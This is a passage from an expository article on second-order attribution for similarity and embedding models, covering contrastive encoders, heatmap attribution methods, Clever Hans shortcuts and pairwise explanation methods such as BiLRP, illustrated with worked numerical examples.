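# Second-order attribution: explaining similarity and embedding models by pairs of input features

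## Encoders, embeddings and attribution

Second-order attribution is a family of methods for explaining why a neural network rates two inputs as similar. Search engines, photo libraries and recommendation systems use such ratings. The network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, and a short formula compares the two lists to produce one score. A high score indicates that two photographs match, but not whether they match because both contain a lorry or because both carry the same company logo in the corner. Second-order methods divide the score among pairs of features, which are small parts of the inputs such as pixels, image patches or words. Each pair takes one feature from each input, so the two logos together receive their own share of the score.

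Most of these methods developed from older techniques for explaining classifiers, which are networks that sort single inputs into classes. To follow them, a reader needs to know how a similarity score is computed and how the older techniques divide a classifier's output among its input features.

### From an input to a similarity score

An encoder is a network that maps an input to a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called the input's embedding. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how to compare them. Suppose an encoder maps three photographs to the embeddings a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (8, 6).

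The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

a · b = 3×4 + 4×3 = 24

a · c = 3×8 + 4×6 = 48

The second score is twice the first because c is twice as long as b, although both point in the same direction. The cosine removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The lengths of a, b and c are 5, 5 and 10, so the cosine of a and b is 24/25 = 0.96, and the cosine of a and c is 48/50, also 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, vectors at right angles (a and (4, −3), for example) have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one, and the term "similarity score" covers both the dot product and the cosine.

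The sum 12 + 12 = 24 already divides the score among the entries of the embedding, but nobody can look up what each entry stands for. A useful explanation has to divide the score among the input's pixels or words.

A Siamese encoder applies one network to both inputs, so two copies of the same photograph always get the same embedding, and swapping the inputs leaves the score unchanged. A dual encoder uses two different networks whose embeddings have the same length, for instance one for images and one for text, so a photograph can be compared with a sentence. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes SimCLR, an image model from Google, as a Siamese encoder. CLIP, OpenAI's model for images and text, is a dual encoder, and its two networks share no parameters, according to *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024).

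### Training without class labels

In SimCLR the training signal comes from altered copies of photographs. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, took a batch of N images and altered each one twice at random, by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. This gives 2N views. The encoder, followed by a small extra network called a projection head, maps each view to a vector z. For two views i and j of the same image, the training procedure minimises

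$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, is a constant that controls how strongly differences between cosines count. The loss falls when the two views of one image have a high cosine and each has a low cosine with the views of all other images. Training of this kind, which pulls matching inputs together and pushes the rest apart, goes by the name contrastive. With a batch of 8,192 images each matching pair competes against 16,382 other views. After training, researchers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

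Barlow Twins, from Facebook AI Research and New York University, also starts from two distorted views of each image, but its loss contains no comparison between different images. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, ran both sets of views through identical networks and computed a table C of correlations across the batch, in which C_ij measures how closely output i for one set of views tracks output j for the other set. The loss is

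$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first term pushes each output to stay the same across the two distortions. The second, weighted by the constant λ, pushes different outputs to carry different information. A simple classifier trained on the resulting embeddings of ImageNet photographs reached 71.4% accuracy with the full loss, 57.3% without the second term and 0.1% without the first.

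In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, the image encoder embeds the images, the text encoder embeds the texts, and the training procedure computes all N × N cosines between them. It then raises the cosines of the N true pairs and lowers those of the N² − N wrong ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion combinations per step. The team had first tried to make a network predict the exact words of each caption, but this was much slower to train than the easier task of matching texts to images.

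None of the three models learned from class labels such as "horse" or "garbage truck", although people wrote CLIP's captions, which often name what is in the picture. Radford and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had called very similar training schemes unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Researchers usually use class labels only afterwards, to train a simple classifier, called a downstream classifier, on the embeddings of a fixed encoder. Such a classifier reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet with Barlow Twins embeddings after the full training run, compared with 76.5% for a network of the same design that learned directly from the labels.

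Each of these training objectives specifies which inputs should end up close together, but not which features should make them close. Any feature that picks out the right partner will lower the loss. Chen and colleagues met this problem while designing SimCLR. Two crops of one photograph tend to have the same mix of colours, and that mix alone is enough to tell most images apart. They suspected that a network could match crops by colour and largely ignore what the images show, so they added random colour distortion.

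### Attribution for a classifier

A classifier's output for one class is a single number f(x), computed from an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on. First-order attribution gives each feature a share R_i of that number. For an image, the shares form a heatmap, which usually shows pixels that raised the output in red and those that lowered it in blue.

**Gradient × Input.** The gradient of f with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. Gradient × Input multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

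$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, regardless of the amounts invested. With 1,000 in the first investment and 50 in the second, Gradient × Input attributes 1,050 to the first and 500 to the second, which add up to the predicted 1,550. In a nonlinear network, these attributions are only estimates. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets each one as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero.

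That approximation can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so the only feature gets a share of zero even though it raised the output from 0 to 1.

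**Integrated gradients**, the remedy proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input. The reference is an uninformative input, such as a black image.

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a share of 1, which is the whole rise in f. In general, the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

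The choice of reference affects the shares. With a black reference image, every black pixel of the real image gets a share of zero, because x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the object is a black cat. With the same reference, two methods can also divide the output differently while their shares still add up correctly. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with zeros as reference, integrated gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over all orders of switching the features from their reference values to their real ones, gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

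**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method, LRP for short. It uses the layered structure of a network. A forward pass computes the activation a_j of every neuron. The procedure then assigns the output value to the output neuron as its "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Under the basic rule, LRP-0, each neuron k hands its relevance R_k to the neurons j below it in proportion to what each contributed, which is the activation a_j times the connecting weight w_jk:

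$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} R_k$$

The fractions for each k add up to one, so each layer passes all its relevance to the layer below, and the shares at the input add up to f(x). This property, called conservation, holds exactly only for networks without bias terms, the constants that many networks add to each neuron's input. In networks with bias terms, part of the relevance goes to the biases.

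A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows the rule at work. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and let

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = 4

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) = 1

f = h₁ + 2h₂ = 6

The output's relevance is 6, of which h₁ receives 4 and h₂ receives 2, the amounts they contributed. The 4 at h₁ splits evenly, because x₁ and x₂ each contributed 2 to it. At h₂ the contributions are 3 and −2, which sum to 1, so x₁ receives 3/1 × 2 = 6 and x₂ receives −2/1 × 2 = −4. In total x₁ gets 2 + 6 = 8 and x₂ gets 2 − 4 = −2, and these add up to 6.

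The gamma rule, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)} R_k$$

Here w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero if it is not, and the user chooses γ. With γ = 0 the formula is LRP-0 again. With γ = 1 the same small network yields quite different shares:

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Sum |
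|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Fall in output when that feature alone becomes zero | 4 | −2 | 2 |

Both rules conserve relevance but give x₂ opposite signs, so conservation cannot determine which set of shares is better. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 6 to 8, which supports the negative sign from LRP-0. For x₁, the gamma rule's share is closer to the effect of removing x₁.

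Gradient × Input also gives 8 and −2 here because, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed, LRP-0 reduces to Gradient × Input in networks that use only ReLU, provided any bias terms are part of the denominator. The gamma rule is one way LRP departs from the plain gradient. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) recommends it as robust for the lower layers of image networks. Users often apply different rules to different layers, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that such mixtures have reflected a model's behaviour better in experiments than any single rule.

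Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different shares for two networks that compute the same function but have different internal structures. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it depends only on the function. LRP was faster in the review's comparison on VGG-16, an image classifier, producing 204 explanations per second against 5.8 for integrated gradients.

### Clever Hans

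In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans became famous in Germany for seeming to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under different conditions and published his explanation in 1907. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. He stopped tapping when they relaxed, so he could answer correctly without doing any arithmetic.

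*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a counterpart in image classification. The paper compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One is a deep neural network, and the other uses Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both scored well on test photographs, including those of horses. LRP heatmaps for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, but those for the Fisher-vector classifier concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text naming the image's source. These source tags were distinctive of horse pictures in this collection, and nobody had noticed.

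The heatmap alone was not conclusive, so the researchers tested it by editing the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs considerably lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's horse score but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also had a fault, which the team missed when looking through its heatmaps by eye but found by grouping large numbers of them automatically. For some aeroplane photographs, the network relied on the padding added at the borders to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Good test accuracy hid both faults because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same peculiarities.

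These heatmaps explained a classifier's output for one photograph at a time. An encoder like SimCLR's gives a similarity score for two photographs instead of an output for a class such as "horse". A source tag that appears in both photographs could raise that score without anyone noticing. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cases with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that passes a similarity score back to pairs of input features. Their choice of pairs over two separate heatmaps depends on what an explanation should look like when the output is a similarity between two inputs.

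## What a heatmap on one input can and cannot say about a similarity

Several papers on pair explanations argue that first-order attribution fails for encoders. They rely on three premises, which are not equally strong: an encoder has no class output to explain, a similarity score depends jointly on the features of both inputs, and a heatmap on one input cannot show which of its features were paired with which features of the other input.

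### The premises

The entries of an embedding have no known meaning, so a user has no obvious entry to explain, as Crabbé and van der Schaar point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022). They also tried networks trained to make each entry track a separate property of the image, such as the position or size of a shape, but heatmaps for single entries were still hard to interpret. On a dataset of simple shapes, increasing this training pressure even made the heatmaps for different entries more alike.

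The difficulty goes away once there is a second input, because the similarity score is a single number. With φ_m(x) for entry m of the embedding of x, it is

$$y(x, x') = \sum_m \varphi_m(x)\, \varphi_m(x')$$

When x′ is fixed, its embedding acts like a classifier's last-layer weights, so any attribution method for classifiers can divide the similarity y among the pixels of x. The lack of a class output therefore makes it harder to explain an embedding, but not a similarity.

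Joint dependence is easiest to see in an encoder that only multiplies its input by a matrix W. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, write its score as

$$y(x, x') = \sum_{i,j} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,j} \rangle\, x_i\, x'_j$$

where W_{:,i} is column i of the matrix. Every term multiplies a feature of one input by a feature of the other. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, make the same point about encoders in general: since the score multiplies two embeddings, every term in it combines the two inputs.

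The product form implies that a feature's effect on the similarity score depends on the other photograph. A logo in one photograph can raise its similarity to a second photograph and contribute nothing to its similarity to a third. A heatmap computed for a particular second photograph already takes this into account, because that photograph's embedding supplies the weights. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim, that the predictions of similarity models "do not depend on individual features", and conclude that first-order methods do not suffice. Taken literally, this is too strong, because erasing a logo from one photograph usually changes its similarity to another, and a first-order method can estimate by how much.

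Two heatmaps contain too few numbers to record how the features of two inputs pair up. If two photographs are each divided into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each heatmap has 49 shares, while the pair matrix has 49 × 49 = 2,401 entries. If the heatmaps give the row sums and column sums of the pair matrix, they impose 97 independent conditions on it and leave 2,304 degrees of freedom.

### Wheel and logo

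Suppose that a photograph has only two features, a wheel and a logo, and that each is either present (1) or absent (0). Both photographs contain both, so x = x′ = (1, 1). Encoder A keeps the features apart, and encoder B adds them together:

A: φ(x) = (x₁/√2, x₂/√2)

B: φ(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

B's embedding is a single number. Both encoders give the two photographs a score of 1, but their pair matrices differ:

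| | A: wheel in photo 2 | A: logo in photo 2 | B: wheel in photo 2 | B: logo in photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel in photo 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logo in photo 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Encoder A matches wheel with wheel and logo with logo. Encoder B matches the wheel in one photograph equally with the wheel and the logo in the other. For both encoders, the heatmap on either photograph assigns 0.5 to the wheel and 0.5 to the logo, so a user who sees only heatmaps cannot tell A from B.

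Editing the photographs shows what the heatmaps get right and what they miss:

| Edit | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the wheel from photo 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove the wheel from both | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Remove the wheel from photo 1 and the logo from photo 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The heatmaps correctly predict the effect of removing one feature from one photograph. The encoders' scores differ only when both photographs change. The last edit leaves a photograph of a logo and a photograph of a wheel, which have nothing in common, but B still gives them a positive score. Their cosine under B is 1 because the cosine of two positive numbers is always 1.

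A dual encoder can go further and match each image feature only with the other feature in the caption. Suppose an image encoder returns (x₁/√2, x₂/√2) and a text encoder returns (x′₂/√2, x′₁/√2), where x₁ and x₂ mark a wheel and a logo in the image, and x′₁ and x′₂ mark the words "wheel" and "logo" in the caption. A picture of only the wheel has nonzero similarity only with captions that contain "logo", and a picture of only the logo has nonzero similarity only with captions that contain "wheel". A photograph and a caption with both features still score 1, and both heatmaps are still (0.5, 0.5).

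### The heatmap adds up the rows

The agreement between the heatmap and the row sums in this example is no accident. Take an encoder that consists of linear layers and ReLUs without bias terms. Multiplying its input by a positive number t multiplies the output of every layer by t, so φ_m(tx) = tφ_m(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives Euler's theorem for functions of this kind:

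$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial \varphi_m(x)}{\partial x_i} = \varphi_m(x)$$

In other words, the Gradient × Input shares of each embedding entry add up to that entry.

For the pair matrix, Eberle and colleagues use a counterpart of Gradient × Input that they call Hessian × Product, which they derive from a Taylor expansion. It multiplies the two feature values by the rate at which the score changes when both features change together:

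$$R_{ij} = x_i x'_j \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x'_j} = \sum_m \left( x_i \frac{\partial \varphi_m(x)}{\partial x_i} \right) \left( x'_j \frac{\partial \varphi_m(x')}{\partial x'_j} \right)$$

Adding up row i leaves the first bracket alone and turns the second into a sum over j, which by Euler's theorem is φ_m(x′):

$$\sum_j R_{ij} = \sum_m x_i \frac{\partial \varphi_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\, \varphi_m(x') = x_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

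The right-hand side is Gradient × Input on the score with x′ fixed. The heatmap on x therefore consists of the row sums of the pair matrix, and by symmetry the heatmap on x′ consists of its column sums. Adding up the row sums gives the whole score, which is how Eberle and colleagues prove conservation for Hessian × Product. Each heatmap correctly summarizes the pair matrix but doesn't show which features of x are paired with which features of x′.

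The small ReLU network from the explanation of LRP shows how much a summary can hide. Use its two hidden neurons as the embedding, φ(x) = (ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)), and compare x = (1, 2) with x′ = (2, 1). The embeddings are (4, 1) and (5, 5), and the score is 25. The pair matrix is:

| | x′₁ | x′₂ | Row sum = heatmap on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 26 | −1 | 25 |
| x₂ | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Column sum = heatmap on x′ | 22 | 3 | 25 |

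The heatmap on x gives x₂ a share of zero, although x₂ takes part in two matches, one of −4 and one of +4. The zero is accurate in the sense that setting x₂ to zero leaves the score at 25. A blank area in a heatmap can therefore mean either that a feature plays no part in the comparison or that its positive and negative matches with different parts of the other input cancel out.

If no pair has a negative share, two heatmaps can sometimes show which features are paired. Suppose the score is 1 and the logo receives 0.9 of it in each photograph. At most 0.1 of the logo's share in the first photograph can come from pairs with anything but the logo in the second, so the logo–logo pair accounts for at least 0.8. When each heatmap is concentrated on one small object, the two are therefore good evidence of a match between the objects, if negative shares are small. When the heat spreads over several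 objects, as with the wheel and the logo, this guarantee no longer holds.

The row-sum result also applies to LRP if conservation holds and the backward pass starts with the term φ_m(x)φ_m(x′) at each embedding entry. It fails for encoders with bias terms. The biases supply part of φ_m(x′), so the shares assigned to the features of x′ no longer add up to it. The heatmap on x then includes credit for matches between a feature of x and the biases, and this credit belongs to no pair of features.

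### A cosine leaves nothing to share out

Many encoders compare inputs by cosine, and for a cosine Gradient × Input behaves quite differently. Take the same kind of encoder and let c(x, x′) be the cosine of the two embeddings. Multiplying x by a positive number t lengthens its embedding without turning it, so c(tx, x′) = c(x, x′). Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

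The shares add up to zero whether the cosine is 0.1 or 0.99, so the red and blue in such a heatmap always cancel out.

For encoder A, take x = (3, 4) and x′ = (4, 3), whose cosine is 0.96. Gradient × Input gives the wheel in x a share of about +0.134 and the logo −0.134. The logo's share is negative even though both inputs contain one, because x already has more logo relative to wheel than x′ has, and adding more logo would turn the two embeddings further apart. The shares show which feature would have to grow for the cosine to rise, not what the 0.96 consists of. For example, two identical photographs have a cosine of 1, which no change can raise, so the gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank.

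The pair version inherits the problem in a stronger form. The sum above is zero for every x′, so its derivative with respect to any x′_j is zero as well, and it follows that

$$\sum_i x_i x'_j \frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial x_i \partial x'_j} = 0$$

for each column j. Rows behave in the same way. In the example the pair matrix has about +0.221 in the wheel–wheel and logo–logo cells and −0.221 in the other two, so each row and each column adds up to zero. The heatmap's values of ±0.134 are not its row sums, which means that the row-sum result holds for dot products and does not extend to cosines.

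The usual fix is to split the dot product among the input features and treat the lengths of the embeddings as a constant divisor. The wheel and the logo then get 0.48 each, which add up to 0.96, and the row-sum result holds again. In an encoder with biases, the Gradient × Input shares of a cosine need not cancel exactly. Their sum is the rate at which the cosine changes when all pixel values rise in proportion, which is still unrelated to the size of the cosine and is near zero if the encoder ignores brightness.

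### Choosing a number to explain

Some researchers accept that an embedding has no natural output to explain and construct one, so that first-order methods can work on it. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the dot product with the input's own embedding. They fix φ(x), define

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \varphi(x) \cdot \varphi(\tilde{x})$$

and apply a first-order method to g_x at the input x itself. The fixed embedding serves as a set of weights, so entries with larger values count for more and entries at zero drop out. For methods whose shares add up to the output they explain, the new shares add up to the squared length of the embedding, minus a constant that depends on the method.

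They tested this label-free attribution on three encoders, one of them a SimCLR network for small photographs. Replacing the pixels with the highest shares with uninformative values moved the embedding much further than replacing random pixels, and integrated gradients found the most influential pixels in all three cases. A second experiment compared encoders for handwritten digits trained on different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in missing parts. The correlations between their heatmaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, so the task changed which pixels mattered.

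Label-free attribution works well for finding which parts of an input shape its embedding, and for comparing encoders in this respect. It cannot explain why two inputs match, because it uses only one of them. For a bias-free ReLU encoder with Gradient × Input, the heatmap is the row sums of the matrix that pairs the input with itself. Encoder A's heatmap for the photograph (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), but the logo contributes nothing to the similarity when the other photograph contains only a wheel.

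Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object to the comparison with the input itself on two grounds. It rules out questions such as why a photograph is similar to pictures of dogs. It also rewards features that move the embedding away from anything at all, including meaningless regions of the embedding space. Their method, COCOA, lets the user choose a corpus C of inputs for comparison and a foil F of inputs to contrast it with. The number to explain is the average cosine with the corpus minus the average cosine with the foil:

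$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \cos(\varphi(x), \varphi(c)) - \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{v \in F} \cos(\varphi(x), \varphi(v))$$

In their experiments, the corpus was usually 100 images of one class and the foil was 1,500 random training images. To check the heatmaps, they started from a blurred image, restored its pixels in order of importance and tracked the probability that a downstream classifier gave to the corpus class. With a good heatmap, this probability rises early, so the area under the curve is large.

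For a SimCLR encoder and images from the corpus class, the area was 0.456 with COCOA and 0.396 with the image's own embedding as the target, both using RISE, a method that masks random parts of the image. Putting the pixels in random order, the baseline, gave 0.269. COCOA's advantage was larger when the image and the corpus belonged to different classes. On X-rays of normal and abnormal bones, COCOA reached 0.590, the image's own embedding 0.330 and random order 0.406. The own-embedding heatmap did worse than random order because it marked the features that made the X-ray resemble itself, and those features counted against the other class. But with integrated gradients on one dataset of small photographs, COCOA reached 0.386, against 0.403 for the own-embedding target.

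COCOA answers contrastive questions well. Lin and colleagues altered photographs and used the originals as the corpus to see what survived. For an English springer spaniel, the heatmaps highlighted the dog's face under every alteration that left the classifier's prediction correct. After a 90° rotation, the classifier predicted "llama" and the heatmap highlighted the body. With CLIP, a caption can replace the corpus, and the heatmaps for "bicycle" and "car" captions highlighted the right vehicle in a photograph that contained both. Other heatmap methods built for CLIP also explain one image against one text.

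The heatmap still does not show which features of the corpus match the highlighted features of x. Lin and colleagues prove that γ(x) equals the dot product of x's embedding, scaled to length one, with a single vector, the average direction of the corpus minus that of the foil. The corpus images affect γ(x) only through this vector. The heatmap can therefore highlight a dog's face in x, but it cannot show whether the face matches the faces in the corpus or the grass behind them.

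A user can recover some of the pairing by choosing the corpus carefully. If the second photograph contains only a wheel, the dot-product heatmap on (1, 1) is (0.5, 0) for encoder A and (0.25, 0.25) for encoder B, which are the wheel columns of their pair matrices. A second heatmap, for a photograph with only a logo, completes each matrix. This approach is exact for linear encoders, but it takes one heatmap for every feature of the second input, and somebody has to decide what counts as a feature and cut it out. In a deep network, cutting out the logo can also change how the network processes it, so the heatmap may describe a different comparison from the original one. The approach works better for a user who already suspects the logo than for one who doesn't know what to look for.

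### Similarity maps for metric learning

Metric learning trains networks to place images of the same person, building or product close together. Researchers in this field had two images to explain from the start. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, worked with convolutional networks whose last convolutional layer produces a K × K grid with a vector α_p at each position p. Averaging these vectors gives the embedding β. The cosine with a second image's embedding β′ then splits over the grid:

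$$\cos(\beta, \beta') = \sum_p \frac{\alpha_p \cdot \beta'}{K^2 \|\beta\| \|\beta'\|}$$

The lengths in the denominator stay constant, so the map sums to the cosine rather than to zero. For networks that take the maximum over the grid instead of the average, Stylianou and colleagues assign each entry of β to the position where the maximum occurred.

Stylianou and colleagues' maps show which regions of each image support a match. For two photographs of one landmark, the maps highlighted the same building, which stood in the foreground of one and the background of the other. For two rooms in different hotels that had a high similarity score, they highlighted similar light fixtures on the headboards. Because the shares are additive, their sum over a region measures how much that region contributes to a match. Stylianou and colleagues used this to rank a database by similarity to one part of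 a query image, for example to find landmarks with similar archways.

Each image gets its own map, so the viewer has to guess which regions of the two images the network matched. In the hotel example, the viewer can easily guess that the network matched the light fixtures with each other, since they look alike, but that guess relies on the viewer's own idea of similarity. The network could have matched a fixture in one room with the headboard in the other.

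Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, showed that such guesses can go wrong. They expanded both averages instead of one, which gives a term for every pair of grid positions:

$$\cos(\beta, \beta') = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p,q} \alpha_p \cdot \alpha'_q$$

Here Z collects the constants. Summing these terms over the positions q of the second image gives a similarity map for the first. In one example with two face photographs, the map on the first highlighted the eyes and the mouth, while the map on the second highlighted only the eyes. But when Zhu and colleagues looked at the individual terms for the mouth in the second photograph, they found a strong response at the mouth in the first. The second mouth's total share was low only compared with that of the eyes, so a viewer could wrongly conclude from the map that it played no part.

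Zhu and colleagues also worked out the effect of bias terms in networks with a further layer after the grid. The score then splits into terms for pairs of positions, terms between each image and the other image's bias, and a constant. They tested the similarity map with and without the terms involving the other image's bias.

Zhu and colleagues therefore had a second-order attribution, but between positions in the last convolutional layer rather than between pixels. Each position in that layer combines information from a large area of the photograph, and stretching the grid to the size of the image does not undo the mixing. Opitz and colleagues raise the same concern about text encoders, where the last layer's vector for a word contains so much information from the rest of the sentence that it no longer represents that word alone. A link between two mouths in the grid connects two late-layer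 vectors, and to find the pixels behind it, a method has to pass each pair back through the earlier layers.

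## BiLRP: passing a similarity score back to pairs of input features

BiLRP passes a similarity score back to pairs of features one layer at a time, from the embeddings down to the pixels or words. Eberle and colleagues published it as a preprint in 2020 and in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2022. It works on a trained encoder whose similarity score is a dot product, and it leaves the encoder unchanged.

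A small encoder with two input features and two embedding entries is enough to follow every step:

φ₁(x) = x₁ + x₂

φ₂(x) = max(0, x₁ − 0.5·x₂)

The inputs x = (1, 1) and x′ = (2, 1) have the embeddings (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5), so their score is 2×3 + 0.5×1.5 = 6.75. The task is to divide 6.75 among the four pairs of features.

### From a linear encoder to a Taylor expansion

Without the max, this encoder would only multiply its input by a matrix W with the columns W₁ = (1, 1) and W₂ = (1, −0.5). The share of each pair is then ⟨W_i, W_j⟩·x_i·x′_j, as for any linear encoder. The dot products of the columns are ⟨W₁, W₁⟩ = 2, ⟨W₁, W₂⟩ = 0.5 and ⟨W₂, W₂⟩ = 1.25, which gives:

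| | x′₁ = 2 | x′₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2×1×2 = 4 | 0.5×1×1 = 0.5 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5×1×2 = 1 | 1.25×1×1 = 1.25 |

The shares add up to 6.75. The max makes no difference for these two inputs because x₁ − 0.5·x₂ is positive for both.

For nonlinear encoders, Eberle and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which rebuilds the value of a function at one point from its value and derivatives at another. With a reference point (x̃, x̃′), and all derivatives computed there, the expansion is

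$$y(x, x') = y(\tilde x, \tilde x') + \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}(x_i - \tilde x_i) + \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial x'_j}(x'_j - \tilde x'_j) + \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x'_j}(x_i - \tilde x_i)(x'_j - \tilde x'_j) + \dots$$

Only the double sum assigns parts of the score to pairs of features. The constant isn't tied to any feature, and the two single sums assign parts of the score to individual features. Explaining the score purely by pairs therefore requires a reference point at which the constant and both single sums are zero.

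Eberle and colleagues choose (δx, δx′) with δ almost zero, which means nearly blank copies of the two inputs. In an encoder made of linear layers and ReLUs without bias terms, shrinking the input by a factor δ shrinks the embedding by the same factor. The parts of the expansion then have simple sizes:

| Part | Size | With δ = 0.01 and y = 6.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | δ²·y | 0.0007 |
| Single features | 2δ(1 − δ)·y | 0.134 |
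| Pairs of features | (1 − δ)²·y | 6.616 |

As δ approaches zero, the pairs account for the whole score. There are no further terms because shrinking an input doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so the embedding changes linearly between the reference and the real input. The reference cannot be exactly zero because every ReLU would then be at its kink, where its derivative is undefined.

This leaves Hessian × Product, which multiplies the two feature values of each pair by the second derivative of the score. In the example, the second derivatives are the column products 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.25, so Hessian × Product reproduces the table for the linear encoder. For any encoder of this kind, the method fixes each ReLU in its current on or off state and explains the resulting linear encoder.

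### Why the derivatives are noisy

Freezing the ReLUs makes the pair shares unstable when a ReLU is close to switching. If the first input changes to x = (1, 1.9), then φ₂(x) = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and φ₂ contributes only 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 to the score. The pair shares it generates are much larger, at 2, −0.5, −1.9 and 0.475, but they nearly cancel. If x₂ then rises to 2.1, the ReLU switches off and all four shares drop to zero, so one entry of the pair matrix changes by 2 while the score barely changes.

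Deep networks contain many ReLUs, and for a given image some of them are usually close to switching on or off. Eberle and colleagues cite earlier findings that the derivatives of deep networks are noisy, and they identify this noise as the weakness of Hessian × Product. The noise enters each pair's share twice, because the share includes the product of a derivative from one input and a derivative from the other.

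### The propagation rule

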